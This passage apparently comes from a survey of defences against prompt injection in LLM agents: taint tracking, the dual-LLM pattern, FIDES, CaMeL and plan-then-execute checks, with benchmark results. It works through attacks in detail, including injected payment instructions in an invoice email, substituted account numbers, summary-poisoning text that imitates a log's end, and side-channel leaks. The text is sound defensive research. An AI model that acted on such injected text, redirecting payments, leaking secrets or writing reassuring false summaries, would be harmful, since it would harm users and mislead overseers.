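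Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the history and lists the relevant regions. The other uses attention scores from a small open model, which estimate how much each input token affects each word of the output. It passes these scores to a classifier trained on 40 AgentDojo cases. The classifier was right 81% of the time on held-out data.

Neither screener has to be right for the labels to be safe. If a screener judges Bob's email irrelevant to the rent, the model requests the rent payment without seeing the email, so the request can carry a trusted label. If the screener wrongly judges the email irrelevant to the invoice, the model has no payee or amount and the task fails. If it wrongly judges the email relevant to the rent, the user has to answer an unnecessary question. If it correctly keeps the email for the invoice, the payment request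 is untrusted and the user has to confirm it, just as they would without a screener.

On AgentDojo's 629 attack cases with GPT-4o, both versions stopped every attack that violated the policy. Under attack, the language-model screener reduced utility by less than 1 percentage point compared with an undefended agent, and the attention screener reduced it by 3 points. Without attacks, the losses were 10 and 7.4 points, respectively. These figures may understate what RTBAS can do, because the test skipped every call that needed confirmation instead of asking a user. The banking tasks took about twice as long and cost about twice as much as without a defence.

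The Slack tasks were again the hardest. Utility was 33% with the attention screener and 22% with the language model, not far above the 20% that Costa and colleagues' basic planner achieved under different labels and policies. Many of these tasks require the agent to read an untrusted website and act on it. Better screening cannot help much with those tasks because the action depends on the untrusted content.

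The screeners also made many mistakes. In a separate test with 37 privacy tasks, the language model screener identified exactly the right categories of private data behind a tool call 70% of the time. The attention screener did so 57% of the time, the same rate as assuming that every piece of private data in the context had been used.

RTBAS relies on its initial labels being correct. In one workspace case, the injected text was in a document labeled as the user's own writing, and RTBAS did not track it.

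#### Permissive propagation: find a smaller context that is enough

Siddiqui and colleagues test influence by leaving documents out. The model first produces a reply y from the full set of documents C. The system then considers a less restrictive label, such as trusted, and keeps only the documents C′ at or below that label. It checks how much less likely y has become by using perplexity, written PP here, which is higher when a model finds a text less likely. The smaller set is good enough if

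PP(y | C′) − PP(y | C) ≤ λ,

where λ is a tolerance that the developer chooses. The model then writes a new reply from C′ alone, and the system returns that reply with the better label.

In one of their examples, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A search returns a trusted page giving 8.4 million and an untrusted page giving around 8 million. Leaving out the untrusted page hardly changes the likelihood of the answer "8.4 million", so the model can answer again from the trusted page alone, and that answer counts as trusted.

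As in RTBAS, a wrong estimate does not let untrusted documents shape the text of a trusted reply, because they are not in the model's context when it writes that reply. The documents can still affect whether a trusted reply appears. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could add distracting material that stops the system from finding a better label, which would make the agent less useful.

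They tested the method on Llama-2, a family of models from 2023.

| Test data | What the test contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent conversations | 40 hand-written cases, 20 of which allowed a better label | Better label in 17 of 20 with the smaller model and 19 of 20 with the larger |
| News articles | 3,465 questions, 647 of which allowed a better label | Better label in 57% with the smaller model and 39% with the larger |
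| Synthetic personal records | 14 documents per question, each with its own label | Exactly the right set of labels in 86% of questions with either model |

Asking the model which documents it had used worked much less well on the synthetic records, giving the right set for 2% of questions with the smaller model and 13% with the larger. The results also depend heavily on λ, and the best value differed between the synthetic records and the news articles, so a developer would have to tune it for each kind of data.

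The search needs one comparison if the only labels are trusted and untrusted. More labels require more model calls, and Zhong and colleagues estimate 16 to 64 extra calls for a typical lattice with four to six levels.

Permissive propagation would leave Bob's payment untrusted, because the model would be unlikely to produce that account number and amount without his email. If the user's own records contained both, the model could produce the same payment from the records alone, and the monitor would allow it. This is safe because the email no longer determines the payment's details.

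#### AgentArmor: reconstruct the dependencies

*AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the record of an agent's run as a program. Before each tool call, it builds a graph of prompts, tool results, tool names and arguments. A language model reads the history and judges which earlier items led to the choice of tool and which supplied each argument, and the system adds these links to the graph. A registry of tools adds effects that the history does not show, such as the folder that a tool creates when it downloads a code repository. Labels then flow along the links and are joined where several links meet. A checker stops the run if low-integrity data reaches something that requires high integrity.

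For Bob's invoice, the graph would link the payment tool's name to the user's request, and the payee, account number and amount to the email. This is more accurate than the basic planner's single label, and it would let a policy treat the decision to pay differently from the payment details.

On AgentDojo, AgentArmor cut the attack success rate from 41% to 3%, while utility in runs without attacks fell from 73% to 72%. Utility under attack was much lower because the system ends the whole run when it detects an attack. It averaged 48% across nine kinds of attack with GPT-4o. A run took about 21 seconds, and constructing the graph took 70% of that time.

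The guarantee is weaker than RTBAS's because everything in the history has already shaped the reply, and only the model's judgement separates relevant inputs from irrelevant ones. If an injected instruction causes a payment and the model wrongly attributes it to the user's request, the payment gets a trusted label and goes through. Wang and colleagues concede that nobody can guarantee this reasoning is correct and that attackers may be able to bypass it.

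Most of the failures had a different cause. In one, the user told the agent to read a file of notices from a landlord and follow the instructions precisely, but an attacker had put a command in the file. The command followed from the user's request, so even a perfect dependency graph would not have settled whether to allow it. AgentArmor has a setting that forbids this kind of delegation, which stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate tasks.

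#### Measuring influence inside the model

*GIF* (2026) proposes a more direct measurement. It computes how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in each part of the input, and uses this to set an upper bound on how much information flows from that part to the output. In one example, an address in the prompt had no effect on the output and scored zero, whereas a method based on attention gave it 9%. A theorem supports the bound, but only for small changes to the text the model read. An attacker can replace the text entirely, so a low score does not yet prove that an email had no influence.

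### Explicit secrecy and implicit flows

Labels support mathematical proofs about what an agent can do, but these proofs cover different kinds of influence. Costa and colleagues show that their loop can enforce a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy. Suppose two versions of the stored data differ only in their secrets, so an attacker can't tell them apart. Explicit secrecy holds if applying the combined effect of the tool calls from a particular run to both versions leaves results that the attacker still can't tell apart.

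Because the definition fixes the calls in advance, it covers secrets that the agent copies into a message but not implicit flows, in which an attacker infers something from which calls the agent made. Suppose the user tells an agent to order a printer only if the bank balance is above £1,000. The order doesn't contain the balance, but the shop learns something about it when the order arrives.

Implicit flows can damage integrity as well. For example, a program could read the first digit of the account number in Bob's invoice and use a separate branch for each possible value, so that if the digit is 7, it writes 7. The digit it writes is a constant in the code, so a tracker that follows only copied data would label it trusted. Repeating this for every digit of the account number would give the attacker's whole number a trusted label.

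Noninterference covers both kinds of flow. For confidentiality, it requires that an attacker see no difference if the secrets are changed and the agent runs again, free to make different choices. For integrity, it requires that changing the untrusted inputs not affect the trusted outputs. Costa and colleagues consider this too strict for secrets, because once a tool might have read something secret, it would essentially forbid every later call to a tool that might produce an effect an attacker can see. An agent that had opened a bank statement could not then visit a public website, because the visit might depend on the statement's contents.

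The basic planner protects integrity better than explicit secrecy implies. Its policy checks the label of the tool's name as well as the labels of the arguments, and the name's label reflects everything the model had read when it chose the tool. Bob's email therefore cannot trigger a payment, even one whose details all came from the user. In a planner that checks only the arguments, the email could trigger such a payment.

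Another way to close it is to track the label of the decisions that led to a step. *SPA* (2026), which checks an agent's plan before running it, does this with a program-counter label. Each step's label is the join of the program-counter label and the labels of the data the step uses. If a plan says to send Bob an apology when his invoice is overdue, the apology would be untrusted even if the user had written it, because whether it is sent depends on the email.

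### What the LLMbda calculus proves

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove noninterference for a small programming language for agents. They start from the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which everything is a function, and add operations to prompt a model, work in a temporary copy of the conversation, and clear the conversation. Programs can label data and test the labels. The language can express many kinds of agent, including ones that run code the model wrote, whereas Costa and colleagues' results concern particular planning loops.

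The theorem compares two programs that differ only in data whose labels may not flow to some level k. If both programs finish, their results and conversations look the same to anyone who can see only data at level k or below. With trusted and untrusted labels, this means that changing an untrusted email cannot change any output labeled trusted, however the model reacts to the email.

The conversation needs a special rule because the absence of a message can reveal a secret. In one of the paper's examples, a program tells the model that x is false. If a secret is true, the program then sends a second message saying that x is true. Finally, it asks for the value of x. When the secret is false, the second message never enters the conversation, so a simple tracker would label the answer public even though it reveals the secret. The calculus prevents this by stopping any program that tries to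 add to a public conversation after a secret has determined which branch it takes. The same rule protects a trusted conversation from branches selected by untrusted data, but it also stops some harmless programs.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The model must be deterministic, so that the same conversation always produces the same reply. Most deployed models sample their replies at random, and Garby and colleagues leave a probabilistic version to future work.
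- All data must already be inside the program. Real agents fetch data with external tools, which the calculus does not yet model.
- The guarantee ignores whether a program finishes, as well as side channels such as timing. An attacker's email may still be able to stop the agent before it pays.
- The program may not test labels freely, because the result of a test can itself reveal something. The theorem covers programs with no label tests, programs that use only one label above the bottom of the lattice, and programs with two restricted kinds of test. One kind stops the program if the test fails, and the other gives its answer a label at least as restrictive as the level it tests for.

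An agent that tracks only trusted and untrusted data satisfies the last condition automatically. One that also tracks secrets has more labels, so it has to use the restricted tests.

Garby and colleagues credit FIDES with noninterference for integrity, but the property Costa and colleagues formally define is explicit secrecy. Garby and colleagues doubt that explicit secrecy is very useful in a language like theirs, because programs can pass functions around as data, which makes it easy to leak a lot of information through control flow alone. This seems a serious concern for agents that write and run their own code.

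The theorem confirms Dongol's point that an agent violates classical integrity when it pays the amount given in an invoice. If two versions of Bob's email contain different amounts, the agent makes different payments, so no program that the theorem covers can pay whatever amount is in the invoice and also label the whole payment trusted.

A policy can require less than that. In Garby and colleagues' main example, an agent takes an address from an untrusted email and sends a meeting reminder to that address. The policy requires the subject and body to be trusted but accepts an untrusted recipient. An attacker who controls the email cannot change the wording of the reminder, but can change who receives it. A similar policy for Bob's invoice would guarantee that the decision to pay came from the user, but the money could still go to whichever account was listed in the email.

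## The dual-LLM pattern: a planner that never reads the data

With taint tracking alone, one email from Bob taints the whole conversation history, and the monitor then blocks the payment. An agent can avoid this by keeping the email out of the history. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed doing this with two language models, one that can call tools but never reads untrusted content and another that reads untrusted content but has no tools.

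### How the two models work together

The planner, which Willison calls the privileged model, can call tools and plans the steps for the user's request. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and anything else an attacker might have written, and Willison assumes it could "go rogue at any moment". The two models communicate through the controller, which is ordinary code. The controller runs each tool, stores the result in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can use that name in a tool call, a prompt for the quarantined model or a message to the user, and the controller fills in the value.

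For Bob's invoice, the pattern works as follows.

| Step | Planner | Quarantined model | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the email | Reads the user's request and asks for Bob's latest email | Sees nothing | Fetches the email and stores it as EMAIL |
| Read the invoice | Sees the name EMAIL and asks for the payee, account number and amount | Reads the email and returns three values | Stores the values as PAYEE, ACCOUNT and AMOUNT |
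| Pay | Requests a payment using the three names | Sees nothing | Replaces the names with the values and calls the payment tool |
| Report back | Writes "I paid AMOUNT to PAYEE" | Sees nothing | Fills in the values and shows the user the message |

The planner orders the payment without seeing the recipient or the amount. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to make a second payment or delete the email, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can do neither. Ordinary code keeps the email away from the planner, so this protection does not depend on how persuasive the instruction is.

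The pattern works only if the quarantined model's text never reaches the planner. Otherwise, an attacker could make the quarantined model repeat the injected instruction in its answer, and the planner would read it. Willison allows one exception, for answers that code has checked against a fixed list of categories.

Some systems are called "dual-LLM" but don't follow this rule. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, includes a "dual-LLM" defence in which the quarantined model summarises each tool result and the planner reads the summary. The developers instruct the quarantined model to copy only plain facts, such as filenames and numbers. If an attacker gets it to ignore that instruction, hostile text can reach the planner, which has tools.

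Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner can undo the protection. It also doesn't protect the user from what the controller displays. The summary of a hostile email could persuade the user to copy private data into a website. Links and images can also send private data to an attacker through their web addresses, and an image does so as soon as it loads. Willison therefore recommended allowing links and images only from approved sites.

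### What FIDES hides and what it shows

The full version of FIDES uses labels to decide what to hide. Suppose the conversation history has label ℓ₀ and a tool returns a value with label ℓ. If ℓ ⊑ ℓ₀, reading the value cannot make the history's label more restrictive, so FIDES shows it to the planner. Otherwise, FIDES stores the value in a variable and shows only the name. It does this field by field, so the planner might see an email's authenticated sender address but only variable names for the subject and body.

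When the planner calls a tool, FIDES replaces each variable name with its value and attaches the value's own label. In the basic planner, every part of a tool call had the same label. In FIDES, the payment for Bob's invoice would be

pay^T(payee^U, account^U, amount^U),

where each superscript is an integrity label. The call itself is trusted because the planner had read only the user's request and some variable names when it made the call. The arguments are untrusted because they came from the email. A policy can therefore set a separate rule for each part. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the decision to send a message and the recipient must be trusted, but the message itself may draw on an untrusted web page.

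FIDES gives the planner two ways to use a hidden value. The planner can send a question about the value to the quarantined model, which stores its answer in a new variable. The answer's label is the join of the labels of the planner's context and of every variable in the question. The planner can also read a variable directly, but this taints the history, and the monitor then blocks most consequential actions.

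A planner can still learn some things about values that are hidden from it. In one test run, the user asked the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. FIDES's simpler version, which cannot open variables, hid the channel names and messages. The planner could still see how many messages each channel had returned, so it picked the channel with none. It completed the task without reading any untrusted text, but anyone who could post in those channels could have changed its choice.

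Garby and colleagues argue that building the two-model split into the architecture is unnecessarily rigid. The LLMbda calculus already lets a program process untrusted text in a temporary copy of the conversation, so a developer can decide where to isolate text for each task.

### Tasks that require the planner to look

Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks according to whether the right sequence of actions depends on the data. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the stored data is d, ignoring calls to the model. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for every possible d:

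S(d₁) ∩ S(d₂) ∩ … ≠ ∅.

A task is data-dependent if no single sequence of actions works for all the data. A planner that passes variables without reading them can do some data-independent tasks on its own, but others also need a quarantined model to process text. The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks in each category.

| Kind of task | Example | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
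| Data-independent | Send the top three emails to a colleague | 47.5 | 0.0 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| Data-independent, with a quarantined model | Summarise the top three emails and send the summary | 47.5 | 90.0 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
| Data-dependent | Check the emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

Bob's invoice belongs to the second category. The planner can fetch the email, have the quarantined model extract the details, and then make the payment itself, whatever the details are. This assumes that the email contains exactly one invoice. If it contains none, the quarantined model might invent the details, and the planner could not detect this.

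The task "Pay Bob's invoice if it matches what I ordered" is data-dependent because whether to pay depends on the invoice's contents. If the planner opens the email to check, the monitor will block the payment. FIDES can instead let the planner read a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model, but this requires a deliberate decision to trust that answer.

A planner that cannot read the data may guess what it contains. In one banking task, the user asked for the price of a New Year's gift. The transaction descriptions were hidden, but there was only one transaction on 1 January, so the planner assumed it was the gift. In another task, the user wanted a password changed if there was a suspicious transaction. The planner changed it after seeing a large amount, without reading what the transaction was for.

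These guesses can inflate a planner's score. A planner that can neither open variables nor query a quarantined model should not be able to complete any of AgentDojo's travel tasks. With policies on, such a planner still completed 44% of them using GPT-4o, but only 4% using o1, a stronger reasoning model. GPT-4o probably guessed many of its answers.

### How well FIDES works

The next table shows the percentage of tasks that FIDES and the basic planner completed with policies on and no attack.

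| Environment | Basic planner, GPT-4o | FIDES, GPT-4o | Basic planner, o1 | FIDES, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 37.0 | 59.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 73.0 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 37.5 | 52.5 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 20.0 | 47.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1, averaged over the four environments. It did worse on the travel tasks, because the policies barely restrict the basic planner there and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly, for instance by confusing their names or calling tools it did not need. o1 made fewer of these mistakes. Many banking tasks that required following instructions in a file were still blocked, as they were with the basic planner.

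No injections succeeded against FIDES with policies on. With policies off, 21 succeeded because its planner could open a variable, read the attacker's instructions and act on them, compared with 152 against the basic planner. The simpler version, which could not open variables, had no successful injections even with policies off. Strict isolation was therefore enough to stop these attacks, but a planner that can open variables also needs a monitor.

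*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a later Microsoft paper, improved FIDES by giving the planner the labels and policies. Before opening a variable, the new planner, PRUDENTIA, has to give a reason and list the tool calls it plans to make next. With o3-mini, a reasoning model, it completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 35.5% for the basic planner with labels. FIDES completed fewer partly because its planner had no way to tell that opening a variable would block its next step.

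Hiding untrusted text can also make an agent more useful under attack. Kolluri and colleagues tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent posts comments or upvotes posts on simulated websites that contain injected instructions. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 63.9% of the Reddit tasks, compared with 36.1% for an undefended agent. The undefended agent was often distracted by instructions that PRUDENTIA's planner never read. These tasks were all data-independent, so they suit this kind of planner particularly well.

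### The attacker can choose the values

The quarantined model cannot choose an action, but it supplies values for the actions the planner chooses. If an attacker replaces the account number in Bob's invoice with their own, the planner will still request the payment it planned, and the controller will send the money to the attacker.

Google DeepMind researchers described this flaw in their paper on CaMeL, a successor to Willison's design, and Willison (2025) then acknowledged it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes, so an attacker who can edit them can have the document sent elsewhere.

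*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains the flaw by distinguishing two properties. Control-flow integrity means that every action the agent takes belongs to the plan made from trusted input. Data-flow integrity means that the arguments and outcomes stay within what the user authorised, even when untrusted data helps set them. The dual-LLM pattern provides only control-flow integrity.

FIDES's labels make it possible to stop this attack, but the policies Costa and colleagues tested would not have stopped it. Their payment policy checked only whether the planner had made the call in a trusted context and ignored the labels on the arguments, so it would have allowed a trusted call to pay an attacker's account. The attack in their tests instructed the agent to make particular tool calls, so the zero success rate is weak evidence about attacks that only change a value.

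The missing check is a rule for each argument. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, propose a monitor called PACT that assigns each argument a role. Recipients, accounts and web addresses are targets and must come from a trusted source, while message bodies and summaries are content and may come from untrusted data. Fan and colleagues describe FIDES as judging whole tool calls, which is true of the payment policy it was tested with, but its labels already allow separate rules for arguments.

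PACT stopped every AgentDojo attack and completed 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks with the three strongest of the five models tested. These results depend on correctly identifying each argument's role and source. On 20 real tools, PACT's automatic system assigned the right role to 87.1% of arguments and identified the right source for 77.4%. It treats uncertain cases cautiously, so many errors should block legitimate actions. However, an account number mistakenly marked as content could let an attacker redirect a payment.

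Checking that a value has the right format is not enough. Santos-Grueiro (2026) points out in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* that a tool call can be well formed even when an attacker supplied its values. For example, an attacker's account number can pass the same format check as Bob's.

Under PACT's rule, the monitor would block the payment to Bob unless the account number came from a trusted source. The user could keep a list of allowed payees, Dongol's example of a rule on arguments. If Bob's account is on the list, the monitor can compare it with the number in the email. If it isn't on the list, the monitor can ask the user to approve the payment. The amount needs a separate limit, because someone who has broken into Bob's email could leave the account number unchanged and raise the amount.

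### False summaries

An attacker can also make the quarantined model return false information about what it read. Costa and colleagues describe a task in which the agent summarises three emails and sends the summary to a coworker. If one email contained an instruction to return an empty summary, the planner would still send a message to the right person, but the message would be useless.

As in the tests of the basic planner, Costa and colleagues did not count attacks that only altered text. In one AgentDojo case, the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel, and a user who booked it might well consider the attack successful.

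False summaries are a serious problem when people act on them. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested models that summarise computer security logs, where an attacker can often control some of the text. One attack inserted text that imitated the end of the log and added a reassuring conclusion. It worked 96% of the time against simple defences. The false summaries omitted the attack, described it in milder terms or concluded that no action was necessary. They almost never explicitly called the activity harmless, so a filter that looked only for that label would have missed nearly all of them. The attack still worked 38% of the time when the system restricted the model's output, because the model could choose a reassuring template.

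The policy could prevent an agent from sending a false summary by requiring the contents of every message to be trusted, but this would also block every accurate summary of untrusted emails. A less restrictive check would show the user that a summary came from an untrusted source, as Costa and colleagues suggest. The user could then decide whether to read the original.

When the agent asks the user to approve Bob's invoice, the controller should display the payee, account number and amount that it will send to the payment tool. A description written by the quarantined model could look correct while the payment went to a different account.

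### Secrets in an answer

The quarantined model can leak private data without calling any tools if the planner sends the model's answer to someone other than the user. Suppose the user asks the agent to reply to an invoice Bob emailed, using private notes about earlier payments to work out what is still owed. The planner gives Bob's email and the notes to the quarantined model, then sends the resulting reply to Bob. An instruction in Bob's email could make the model copy all the notes into the reply. The planner has already decided to send the reply, so the attacker only needs to change its contents.

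*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) includes this possibility in its threat model for dual-LLM agents. An injection can corrupt only the quarantined model's answer, but the attacker may choose how that answer depends on everything in the query, including secrets. The simplest precaution is to leave any private data the question doesn't require out of the query. In this example, the planner could give the quarantined model the outstanding balance instead of the full notes.

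When answering a question requires secrets, confidentiality labels can prevent the leak. The answer inherits the restrictions on the notes, so if Bob may not read them, the monitor blocks the reply. The monitor also blocks legitimate replies that draw on the notes, and the user would have to approve those.

FIDES tracks these labels, but the email policy used in its tests would still allow the leak. That policy permits an email if its recipients may read the contents or if the planner decided to send it in a trusted context. Costa and colleagues reasoned that a disclosure from a trusted context is probably intentional. Here, the decision to reply was intentional, but the attacker chose which secrets went into the reply. A stricter FIDES policy requires both conditions and would stop the leak, but in the AgentDojo tests Costa and colleagues applied it only to the tool that adds participants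 to calendar events.

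## Plan-then-execute: fixing the steps before reading

FIDES hides untrusted text from its planner, but it still calls the planner after every step. A plan-then-execute agent calls its planner only once, before it opens any email or web page. The planner writes the full sequence of tool calls from the user's request, and executors carry it out. Text that the agent reads later cannot add a step because the planner has already finished.

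### Control-flow integrity

In the usual agent loop, called ReAct (for "reason and act"), the model chooses each step after reading the result of the last one. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) compares this design with plan-then-execute. A ReAct agent can respond at once to an unexpected result, but an injected instruction can also take effect at once. A plan-then-execute agent is less flexible but more predictable, and a person can inspect its plan before any step runs. It is often cheaper too, since the large planning model runs once and smaller models or ordinary code can do the rest.

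The security benefit is control-flow integrity, which the dual-LLM pattern also provides. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally. A control-flow plan is a program, written in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order, given the values that earlier tools return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it always follows a control-flow plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as descriptions of the tools.

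Under this definition, a plan may contain branches, and untrusted data may decide which branch runs but cannot add one that the planner did not write. An attacker who steers the agent into a harmful branch has therefore not broken control-flow integrity. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* explores this gap for agents that operate a computer.

The definition also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy. If a stranger wrote one of the tools, its description could influence the plan. *SPA* describes ACE, a system that prevents this. ACE's planner works with abstract tools, which state only what the task needs, such as a way to send money. It never receives the names or descriptions of the installed tools. A separate stage then matches each abstract tool to an installed one, and the system verifies the resulting plan before running it.

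A fixed plan does not protect the data that passes between its steps. In an example from Del Rosario and colleagues, an agent plans to find a company's latest report on the web and email a summary to the chief executive. Whoever controls the website cannot make the agent email anyone else, but can put a phishing message in the summary. A fixed plan for Bob's invoice also rules out a second payment, but the money can still go to any account listed on the invoice.

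### CaMeL: a plan written as a program

CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", adds checks on the data. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Its planner writes the plan as a program in a restricted version of Python, a language that models already write well. Willison illustrates this with a short program that finds an address in an email and sends a reminder to it. A program for Bob's invoice could look much the same:

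```
email = get_latest_email(sender="Bob")
invoice = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the payee, account number and amount in [email]",
    output_schema=Invoice,
)
send_money(
    recipient=invoice.account,
    amount=invoice.amount,
)
```

The second statement calls a quarantined model, as in the dual-LLM pattern, and requires an answer in a format named Invoice. The planner receives neither the email nor the answer.

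A custom interpreter runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. As in taint tracking, a value computed from other values inherits their sources, so the account number and the amount are both tagged with the email as a source.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the arguments against a policy for that tool. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the policy that CaMeL used for payments on AgentDojo. That policy allows a transfer only if the recipient came from the user alone and is permitted to see all the other arguments. If an attacker substitutes their own account number in Bob's invoice, the payment fails the first condition, because the number came from the email. The system can then block the payment or ask the user to approve it.

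Bob's real account number fails the same condition. Xiang and colleagues give a very similar request, to pay a bill from a named email address, as an example of a legitimate task that the policy blocks. In other cases the policy is too lenient, because it doesn't check where the amount came from. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for flowers from a particular shop, and the agent looks up the price online. The user named Joe, so the policy allows the payment even if a hostile web page has inflated the price. A user who typed Bob's account number would have the same problem, since the email would still set the amount.

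Writing the program first makes the labels more useful. Once an ordinary agent has read an untrusted email, it can never satisfy the policy that Garby and colleagues set for meeting reminders, because the subject and body it writes afterwards are tainted. If the planner writes the program beforehand, the subject and body are its own text and remain trusted.

### What CaMeL costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection succeeded within its threat model. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

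Later tests found larger losses. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Under attack, CaMeL completed 35.4% of tasks, compared with 48.3% for the undefended agent. It also used about seven times as many tokens.

The losses arise partly because the planner has to write code to process each tool's output without seeing an example of it, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output first. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the return format to every tool before CaMeL worked reasonably well. Even then, CaMeL reduced task completion on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that better models are less hampered by having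 to plan without seeing the data. The researchers had turned off all the data policies, so these losses came only from separating the plan from the data.

Policies further reduce the number of tasks completed. Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with four models from 2026. Depending on the model, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks without policies and 4 to 6 with them.

Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Strict policies mean users will see many requests for approval, and Willison worries that tired users will agree to everything. He doubts that users should have to think about security policies at all, since he finds them hard to reason about himself after two decades in application security.

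### Side channels

CaMeL's designers also showed that private data can leak through the steps a program takes. Narisetty and colleagues list two leaks that worked and a third that CaMeL's implementation mitigates. The first is an indirect dependency, where a private value affects whether or how often the program does something an outsider can see. In the second, an attacker triggers an error, and where the program stops reveals something about the data. The third uses timing, since how long a step takes can depend on private data.

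Suppose the program for Bob's invoice also sends Bob a receipt after paying. If the user's balance is too low, the payment tool reports an error, the program stops, and Bob gets no receipt. Bob chose the amount, so he learns that the balance is below it, and a few more invoices would narrow down the balance. The balance never appears in a tool call, so a policy that checks only argument tags would not catch the leak.

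These are implicit flows, and control-flow integrity does not prevent them because the agent never leaves its plan.

### Checking the whole plan before it runs

CaMeL's interpreter checks each call only when the program reaches it, so an agent may have sent two messages before the policy blocks the third. A complete plan can be checked earlier. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou and Eckhoff, 2026) translates CaMeL's program into a finite set of states labeled with tool calls and data sources. A model checker then explores every possible path through these states and tests each path against policies about the order of events. Such a policy could forbid any path on which data from an email reaches a payment.

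If a path breaks a policy, the model checker returns that path as a counterexample, which the planner can use to repair the plan. For Bob's invoice, the counterexample would show the account number passing from the email to the payment tool. The planner could then change the plan to take the number from the user's saved payees instead. This revision is safe because the agent has not read anything yet.

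*Soteria* (2026) verifies before running a plan that every tool call meets the tool's stated preconditions, that the plan never gets stuck partway, and that every possible run obeys the policies. Checking a plan in advance can establish that an account number will come from Bob's email, but not that it will be the number of Bob's account.

### When the plan no longer fits

The main practical weakness of a fixed plan is that it may turn out to be wrong. Xiang and colleagues, from NVIDIA and Johns Hopkins University, argue that general-purpose agents often need to replan. In one of their examples, an agent plans to fetch last week's sales from a billing service, but the service has retired the address the plan uses. An agent that cannot change its plan will repeat the failed call. In another, a coding agent has to run tests and fix whatever fails. Each failure determines what to do next, and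 each fix may cause a new failure.

The planner could add branches for a few likely errors, but nobody can list every bug in advance. The agent's permissions may also need to change. For example, an agent investigating a crash might discover that the evidence is in a log file no one had thought to let it read.

AgentDojo mostly doesn't expose this problem, because few of its tasks require replanning. *AgentDyn* puts the number at 6 of 97. Costa and colleagues' classification implies that the right actions depend on the data in about 20 tasks, but a program with branches could handle many of those without revision. Paying a bill stored in a text file requires neither branches nor replanning, because an agent can predict from the request that it will read the file and then send the money.

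All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* require replanning, and they take an average of 7.1 steps, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. CaMeL completed none of them when Hao Li and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o-mini. Li is the first author of both AgentDyn and DRIFT, a rival to CaMeL, so the benchmark tests what DRIFT was designed to do. Still, a system that cannot revise its plan is likely to fail tasks chosen because they require replanning.

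When a plan fails, the planner can read the error message and write a new plan, but an attacker may have written that message. Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kaer* that a system that rewrites its plan and policy from everything its agents have returned is again choosing each step from untrusted content, as a ReAct agent does. An attacker's text can then change the policy that was supposed to contain it.

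Xiang and colleagues accept that replanning creates this risk and want the system to check each revision. Ordinary code can reject an address outside an approved list, but it cannot judge whether a new address serves the user's purpose. They would let a model decide, but show it only a structured record of the proposed change, never the raw text behind it. They concede that this gives no formal guarantee. The attacker may also have chosen the new address that the model has to judge.

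### DRIFT and PlanGuard: checking an ordinary agent against a plan

DRIFT and PlanGuard both let an ordinary agent read untrusted content and choose its own tool calls. A separate planner that sees only the user's request and the tools writes a plan in advance, and the system compares each of the agent's calls with that plan. The two systems respond very differently when a call departs from the plan.

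DRIFT's planner writes the shortest sequence of tools that should complete the task, with a checklist of each tool's arguments and where their values should come from. When the agent requests a tool outside the sequence, DRIFT allows it if the tool only reads data. If the tool would change data or contact someone else, a model called the validator judges whether the call matches the user's intent. DRIFT adds approved calls to the plan and asks the user about the rest. Another model, the isolator, looks for instructions in tool results that conflict with the user's request, and the system masks those instructions before the agent stores the results.

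Li and colleagues measured the effect of each part on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. All figures are percentages.

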